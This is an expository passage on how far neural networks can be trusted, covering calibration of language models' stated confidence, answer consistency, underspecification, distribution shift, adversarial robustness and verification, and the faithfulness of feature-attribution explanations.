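A plausible score can still reward exaggerated confidence. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, proposed measuring trust by scoring each of a network's answers as its confidence when the answer is right, and as one minus its confidence when the answer is wrong. They wanted to penalise undeserved confidence, but a network that is right 70% of the time averages 0.58 if it reports 70% confidence and 0.70 if it reports 100%. The same exaggeration would worsen its Brier score from 0.21 to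 0.30.

### Can users rely on a language model's stated confidence?

Language models assign a probability to each word they might produce next, but users usually see only the text. To gauge a model's confidence, they usually have to ask it for a percentage, which may not match those probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence the models state.

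Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent models and found none in any of them. They also think common training practice makes calibration worse. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains.

Independent tests give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some questions that only a person present at a certain place and time could answer. Guessing every answer with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute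 per question (0.105), though one volunteer is weak evidence of how people in general would score.

Several other studies compare models' average stated confidence with how often they were right:

- *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models to spot artificial faces.
- *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) had them name the author of a text.
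- Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, used a chart-reading quiz and a harder set of questions that require linked look-ups in financial documents.
- *Blind Spots* (2026) asked for the chance of completing a command-line task before the model started on it.
- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did the same with 87 open conjectures in geometry.

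| Task | Model | Confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-made portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1 |
| Naming a text's author | Claude Fable 5.2 | −9.5 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38 |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 |
| Look-ups in financial documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 16 |
| Command-line tasks | GLM-5.2 | 13 to 15 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 38 to 41 |
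| Solving open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 51 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is almost perfectly calibrated on portraits and charts but not on the financial documents, where it still reports about 98% confidence but is right about 82% of the time. So good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern among specialised models that check text for false statements. The choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the model only 15%.

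Forecasts made before any work starts look especially poor. The model's estimates of its chance of solving each conjecture averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine of the 87, or 10.3%. This gap probably overstates its usual overconfidence, because the model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favors estimates that are too high. The ratings were still somewhat useful for ranking, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70.

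### Being right every time

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A score based on one try per question doesn't show this. Imagine two chatbots that are both right 97% of the time. One always fails on the same 3% of questions, and the other has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question. If someone asks every question four times, the first chatbot gets 97% of them right all four times, but the second does so for only about 89%.

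In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google built a test of this kind of consistency. They began with widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, sorted the skills involved into narrow categories, and wrote new questions for each. In one question, the model sees a picture and must count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if it was simple and relatable, if it was surprising to see a model fail it, and if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants.

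The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Kelly and colleagues describe this as the difference between a model's ceiling, or what it can do at least once in several tries, and its floor, or what it does every time. The ceiling was 100% for the top five, and the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across all 18 models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

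These percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail on easy questions in general, because the exam contains questions that some model had already got wrong within four tries, which favours questions on which models are erratic. They are better evidence that a model can have a very high single-try score and a noticeably lower floor. The floor matters more to someone who wants to automate a task without checking each result. It may also be improving more slowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which covers 24 months of models up to early this year, found only small gains in overall reliability, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

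### Equal scores, different models

Two models can also have the same score and calibration on a test set and still behave differently in use. In the small credit network, hidden unit B outputs zero for anyone whose income is at least as high as their savings. If the training and test data contain only such people, the output weight on B could be 3, 0 or 30 without changing any prediction on that data. But an applicant with savings of 2 and income of 1 would get a limit of 6, 3 or 33 respectively.

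D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same expected error. The model it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices).

Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. All the copies were about 75.9% accurate on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures did not help predict its score on the altered ones. A larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, was much more accurate on the altered pictures, but its copies' scores also varied.

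The same thing happened with a network designed to detect diabetic eye disease. Ten copies performed similarly on photographs from the four types of camera used in training, but varied more on a fifth type. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the familiar types and clearly different calibration on the new type. Only 287 photographs came from the new type, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the extra variation.

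Here the data permit both good and bad solutions, and chance determines which one a network learns. In the pneumonia case, the data favored a shortcut that any well-trained network would be likely to learn. Readable models can also vary in this way. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives of groups of closely related genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British people, but their performance varied far more on everyone else.

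They propose testing for the behaviour that a use requires, for example by using photographs from a new camera, scoring each group of patients separately, or comparing outputs for pairs of inputs that differ in one irrelevant detail. The results apply only to the trained network that was tested, not to other networks produced by the same training procedure. If a hospital retrains an approved network on the same data with a new random seed, it should run the tests again.

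### How much can testing establish about a black box?

None of these measurements requires looking inside the model. A hospital that can't explain any of the model's outputs may still know that 15% of its flags are correct among patients like the hospital's own, how much to trust a stated probability, and how often repeating a question changes the answer. For many purposes that is good evidence, and a plausible explanation of how the network works couldn't replace it.

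The rarer an error is, the more tests it takes to rule out. If a model makes no mistakes in $n$ independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 tests without an error, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. A high average score can also hide serious failures that affect only a few people. If a model is wrong about every member of a group that makes up one in 200 patients, those errors lower its overall accuracy by only half a percentage point, and testers will miss the problem unless they score that group separately.

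Counting a model's errors after it goes into use can catch some of what the first tests missed, but only where the right answer eventually becomes known. A lender learns which approved customers fail to repay, but it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it can't count how often it wrongly turns people down, however long it keeps records.

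## What does robustness require, and can it be guaranteed?

Robustness is how well a model's behaviour holds up when its inputs change. Some changes arise in ordinary use, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or fog covers a road. These are often large and easy to see, but nobody picks them to cause errors, so it makes sense to measure how much accuracy falls on average. Other changes are deliberate, as when someone alters a picture so that a network will misread it. These may be too small to see, but an attacker can search billions of them for the most harmful one, so the worst case matters more.

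### When the world differs from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as with X-rays from a new scanner. In label shift, some answers become more common, as when an epidemic increases pneumonia cases. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, as when an income that was enough to repay a loan may no longer be enough after interest rates rise. A hospital that knows the new disease rate can often correct for label shift with arithmetic, but concept shift usually calls for new data with known answers.

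More training data doesn't reliably make a network more robust. ImageNet-C tests networks on ordinary photographs with added blur, noise, fog and similar damage at five levels of severity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that going from 400 million to two billion training images lowered one network's average failure rate on this test only from 38.4% to 37.5%. Using a larger network helped much more. Of two networks trained on the same two billion images from another collection, the larger failed 22.0% of the time and the smaller 33.3%. But even a still larger network, trained on five billion images, failed 39.3% of the time at the harshest level, compared with 6.4% at the mildest.

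The best recent evidence from outside photography comes from tests of tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on many tables to make predictions from a new one, such as a table of patients or borrowers. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them on three datasets with label, socioeconomic and geographic shifts, and all nine got worse under every kind of shift. Models pretrained on real tables scored higher than those pretrained on artificial ones, but their scores fell about as much when the data shifted, so a buyer still has reason to prefer the more accurate model but not to expect a smaller drop from it.

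*OODBench* (2026) found that ten leading models that work with both images and text all did significantly worse on unusual driving scenes than on familiar ones. A scoring model chose the unusual scenes, so the result doesn't show how often a car would meet one.

Nobody can prove in advance how well a network will perform at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, because nobody has an exact description of the images that will arrive there. Small deliberate changes to an image are easier to describe, so most attempts to guarantee robustness have dealt with those.

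### How tiny changes add up

A network is locally robust at an input $x$ if no input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ changes its output:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The distance can be the largest change to any one pixel ($\ell_\infty$), the straight-line distance ($\ell_2$), or the number of pixels changed ($\ell_0$). An adversarial example is an input close to the original that the network classifies differently, although a person would give both the same answer. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) shows a green traffic light that a network classified as red after one pixel changed, and a medical record whose classification changed from "positive" to "negative" after two words were misspelt.

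A linear model is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose a model scores a picture by a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. Someone raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01. Each change raises the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together they raise it by 10. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.1. A model can therefore handle camera noise well but fail when someone chooses changes of the same size to match the signs of its weights.

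*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed this as an explanation for deep networks too, whereas earlier work had suggested that their nonlinearity was to blame. The explanation requires a network to be roughly linear around each input, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this and found that the networks were more nonlinear in adversarial directions than in random ones. The sum therefore shows that a linear model can be fragile, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are.

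### Training against the worst case

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs. As a formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \; \max_{\lVert x_i' - x_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are a training image and its right answer, and $L$ is the loss. The maximum is over changes to the image, and the minimum is over the weights. For each image, the training program searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. It nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the loss and pulls back any pixel that has moved past the allowed limit, typically repeating this ten times. Then it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

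For the linear model, the maximum can be calculated exactly. The worst change lowers the right answer's score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Adversarial training therefore discourages a model from spreading its decision over thousands of small weights. In a deep network, the inner search only approximates the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the ten search steps make each round of training take about nine times as much compute.

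RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such networks with AutoAttack, a set of four standard attacks. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacks change each pixel value by up to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The last row of the table below comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the other rows come from the 2020 leaderboard.

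| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of the leaderboard, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Most robust of the 98 networks in *VanillaBench* | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The record network dates from 2024 and uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that blocks small variations in the network's internal signals. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, reached 76.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 56.4% under attacks with changes of up to 4 levels. They added artificial images from a generator to the training data and trained the classifier's internal representations to resemble the generator's.

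Progress may be slow from here. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes and extrapolated from the results. They predict that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors. They also showed people the attacked images and estimated that people would get only about 90% right as well, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its original label. The human study was small, but it points to a fault in the test. Changes of up to 8 levels per pixel are supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, and apparently they sometimes don't. A network that kept its answer on every such image would therefore sometimes be wrong.

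A high score under attack also doesn't guarantee robustness, since a better attack may succeed where four standard ones failed. This has happened often, and four of the published defences on the 2020 leaderboard scored below 2% under AutoAttack.

### Checking every possible change

Verification means proving that no harmful change exists, instead of searching for one. The credit network from earlier is small enough to verify by hand. Its limit is 2 × A + 3 × B, where A is savings + 0.5 × income − 1, B is savings − income, and each counts as zero if negative. An applicant with savings and income of 1.5 gets a limit of 2.5. A lender might want to prove that this limit never exceeds 3.3 if savings and income each change by at most 0.1.

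A quick method bounds each unit separately. A is at most 1.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.4, and B is at most 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, so the limit is at most 2.8 + 0.6 = 3.4. That isn't good enough, but it isn't a counterexample either, because A needs an income of 1.6 to reach its maximum while B needs an income of 1.4. An exact method splits the problem by whether B is on or off:

- If B is off, the limit is 2 × A, which is at most 2.8.
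- If B is on, the limit is 5 × savings − 2 × income − 2, which is at most 3.2.

So the lender's claim is true. The quick method never certifies a false claim, but it may fail to certify a true one. The exact method always determines whether a claim is true, but it has to check more cases.

Exact verification is hard because there are so many cases to check. A network with $n$ rectified linear units (ReLUs), hidden units that are each either on or off, can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

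Their own method avoids checking many of the cases. It lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs don't resolve the violations. They tried it on 45 prototype networks for a drone collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible on/off patterns, but they still proved several properties, such as that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

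Researchers now compare verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and reports that the best ones combine quick bounds with splitting. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108, though its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote much of it from their prompts.

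The problems run from the drone networks up to an image classifier with 138 million weights, where some tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. Proofs for realistic changes to whole images are much harder to get. In one test, Ladner and colleagues describe networks whose training was designed to make proofs easier, with 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Accuracy on ordinary images | Proved correct for every allowed change | Undecided |
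|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At 8 levels, the proofs cover about 35% of the images, while the best adversarially trained network withstands the standard attacks on about 75%. The difference arises partly from missing proofs and partly because training for provability greatly reduces ordinary accuracy here.

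The tools make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, and one unfinished tool did so 955 times. The organisers eventually want to require tools to write out proofs that a separate program can check.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing works on much larger networks because it never looks at their weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, run the network on every noisy copy, and return the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no change to the image shorter than

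$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, with length measured as straight-line distance. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ about −2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

This is because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the clouds before and after the change largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which network, among all those with the same probabilities, would have the largest drop in its top class's probability after the shift. In this example, a shift of length 1 could lower that probability from 99% to about 63% at worst, and lowering it to 50% would take a shift of at least 1.16.

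Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. If 300 fresh noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 95% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which more samples can reduce. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network hundreds of times or more per image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.

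These lengths are small. Changing every pixel value of a standard ImageNet picture by 4 levels, as the ImageNet attacks above may do, moves it a straight-line distance of about 6. A certificate of 1.16 doesn't cover that change, even though a viewer might hardly notice it.

### When the input is text

Researchers have no agreed definition of a small change to text. "The patient has a fever" and "the patient has no fever" differ by one word but mean opposite things, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. Whether changing a few letters matters depends on which letters they are.

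One way around this is to turn sentences into lists of numbers and measure the distance between the lists. For a competition benchmark called safeNLP, researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. A tool then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a rewording the researchers didn't generate may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

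Checking every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would need, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of texts. Verification becomes practical only if someone can describe the relevant texts with a compact rule, such as a grammar.

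Language models also face a broader range of natural shift, including new dialects, laws and software tools. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that keeping them robust is closer to monitoring a changing system than to certifying a fixed classifier. A fall in scores on new prompts may only mean that the prompts are harder. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) accounts for this by building 192 pairs of datasets from real users' prompts. It compares models trained on the first dataset in each pair with models trained on the second, whose scores show what was achievable on the new prompts.

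### What a proof leaves out

A guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Katz and colleagues developed an automatic method because, they say, large networks are incomprehensible to humans. Cohen and colleagues write that the smoothing theorem "assumes nothing" about the network.

A locally robust network can still be wrong, because local robustness only means that small changes to the input don't change the answer. For example, a program that calls every patient healthy is perfectly robust. A pneumonia-detection network that relies on signs of which hospital took the X-ray could pass every test of small pixel changes and still fail at another hospital, where the images differ by far more than a few brightness levels.

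Developers can sometimes include natural changes in a proof, but they then face Wing's problem of describing unseen data. One competition benchmark covers slanted handwritten digits. It uses a second network to create the slant, so the guarantee holds only for slants that network can produce. Another benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

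Someone also has to think of the change, and opacity makes that harder. Pomerleau could see in a diagram of the weights that his driving network depended on roadside grass, so he knew to worry about roads without any. He would not have got that idea from a proof that the steering stays steady when each pixel changes slightly.

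## Do explanations of a network's outputs match what it computed?

A diagram of the weights was enough for Pomerleau because his network had only four hidden units. For larger networks, people usually use a post hoc explanation method to work out which parts of an input mattered. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes two such methods, LIME and SHAP, as dominant in applied research. They run on almost any model and give results that are easy to read, but it is much harder to tell whether the results are faithful to what the model computed.

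### Four ways to explain one output

The small credit network from earlier is enough to show what the main methods calculate. For applicants with savings of 2, it sets these limits:

| Income | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose an applicant with an income of 3 wants to know how her income affected her limit of 5.

A *gradient* explanation gives the slope of the output with respect to each input. The slope for her income is 1, because near an income of 3, each extra unit adds 1 to the limit. An image classifier has one slope per pixel, and displaying the slopes as brightness produces a saliency map. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation sets negative slopes to zero at each hidden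 unit on the way back from the output to the pixels, and its pictures look sharper.

*LIME* generates inputs near the real one, runs the network on them, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The weights are the explanation. If LIME uses incomes of 2, 3 and 4, the weight on income is 1. If it uses all seven incomes in the table and counts them equally, the weight is about 0.14, because the fall and the rise nearly cancel out. LIME normally gives nearby inputs more influence, but someone still has to decide which inputs count as nearby.

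*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model outputs 10 with no features, 30 with feature A, 20 with feature B and 60 with both. If A joins first, it adds 20 and B then adds 30. If B joins first, it adds 10 and A then adds 40. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders, so A gets (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 and B gets (30 + 10) / 2 = 20. Together they account for the whole rise from 10 to 60. For a set $F$ of $n$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

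$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP, the usual software for this, often estimates the values from a sample.

A network can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap from a baseline, such as other people in the training data. If the baseline is someone with the same savings and no income, whose limit is 8, the applicant's income gets 5 − 8 = −3 and her savings get 0. Integrated Gradients, a related method, adds up the slopes on the way from the baseline to the applicant. The slopes are −2, −2 and 1, so income again gets −3. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of filling in missing features give very different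 results. Some of these methods assign importance to features that the model never uses.

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the applicant's limit would have been 6 if their income had been 4 or 1, or if their savings had been 2.5. These explanations are easy to check, but there are usually many of them, and none describes how the network computed the actual limit of 5.

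### Conflicting explanations of the same case

So the effect of the applicant's income is 1, 0.14 or −3, depending on the method, and all three are calculated correctly. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree about the same prediction.

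Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a common way to estimate Shapley values) and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on fewer than 10% of the top 11 words and their positions. On images, the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, which is practically none. LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of about 0.90, but they scored larger patches of the image instead of single pixels. They are also closely related methods, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is faithful.

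Disagreement doesn't prove that a method is wrong, because the methods measure different things. The slope of 1 describes the effect of a small rise in the applicant's income, while −3 compares her with someone who has no income. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, recommend treating explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function. The mean and the median of a country's incomes also differ, though neither is false. People know what a median is for, but when Krishna and colleagues showed users pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

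### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a trained network. They suspected that those maps showed the photograph rather than the reasons for the network's output.

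To find out, they took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random ones, a block of layers at a time, starting from the output. They recomputed the maps after each of the 17 steps. By the last step, nothing the network had learned was left, so a map that still looked the same couldn't explain what it had learned. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of those labels. These networks could only guess on new images, so their maps should differ from those of properly trained networks.

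Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks were randomized, but the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to zero almost immediately when the rankings included positive and negative signs. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline, often a black image, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are random.

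Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that these failures came partly from the choice of images. If a picture shows only a handwritten digit on a blank background, a map of almost any network will highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right map is known and differs from the one a random network would give. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The paper presents these maps as examples and doesn't count results systematically, but they show that the method can depend on what a network has learned.

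Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the randomization test is scored. It rewards maps that change a lot, so pure noise gets an excellent score. They also blurred the supposedly important regions of images and measured how much the output changed. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on this second test. One reason for the conflicting results is that the randomization test leaves the early layers intact while it randomizes the later ones. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the patch has no effect on the output, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomization.

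That last argument doesn't cover the final step, when the early layers are random too. Still, the replies make a convincing case against using the test to rank methods, since a useless method can pass it and a useful one can fail. But they don't make it any safer to judge a map by how sensible it looks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but think the test may be too weak to tell good methods from bad.

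### What an attribution cannot reveal

An attribution is a list of scores, one for each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are popular partly because their attributions are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with these properties can fail to do better than guessing on some of the questions people use them to answer.

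The credit network shows how this can happen. Reducing the applicant's income to 2 would lower her limit to 4, but because her income has a score of −3, she might conclude that a lower income would help. An applicant with an income of 6 would get a score of 0, because her limit of 8 equals the baseline, but one more unit of income would still raise her limit to 9. In both cases the score depends only on the limits at the applicant's income and at zero. If another network had the same limits for incomes from 2 to 6 but a limit of 2 for no income, the first applicant's score would be 3 instead of −3, even though the limits around her income would be the same.

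The proof generalises this trick. For any behaviour near an input and any score, there is a model that has both, as long as the class of models is flexible enough to bend elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't rule out either a rising or a falling output. In the terms used earlier for medical tests,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

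for any rule that decides from the score alone. If a rule detects a falling output at least 80% of the time whatever the network, there must be a network with a rising output that it gets right at most 20% of the time. A coin that lands on "falling" 80% of the time does as well.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on the networks people train in practice. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output is sensitive to small changes in the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images. Even for the simple family of formulas $ax^n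 - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope at one particular point at least a quarter of the time.

Shapley values can be correct despite the theorem. The score of −3 correctly answers a question about the baseline, and for linear models all these methods also answer the local questions correctly. To answer a question about nearby inputs, someone can instead run the network on many of them. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, if the network's output doesn't change too steeply. But the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, so this works best when someone already suspects a few of them.

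A saliency map can help researchers choose which image features to test, as it did for DeGrave and colleagues with chest X-rays. They tested each suspected feature by editing the images, so an unfaithful map might have led them to make some useless edits or miss a shortcut, but it couldn't have made them believe in an effect that wasn't there. The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends imperfect methods more generally and calls the demand for flawless ones "explainability perfectionism".

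### Newer definitions and tests

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly added to the doubts about attributions, though some proposes repairs. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* starts from cases where even exactly computed scores mislead about which feature has more influence, and offers a corrected definition. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, want to replace SHAP with methods based on logic, such as the sufficient reasons that Barceló and colleagues studied. These are exactly correct by definition but hard to compute for a network.

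When two features carry nearly the same information, as income and the ratio of debt to income often do, equally accurate models can rely on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features by importance can then reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. If two models rely on different features, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them or declare a tie. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they propose averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties. Each ranking may still be faithful to its own model, so this is as much a problem of underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues described, as of explanation. But a lender who tells an applicant that income was the main factor may be giving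 her a reason that could change if the model were retrained with a different random seed.

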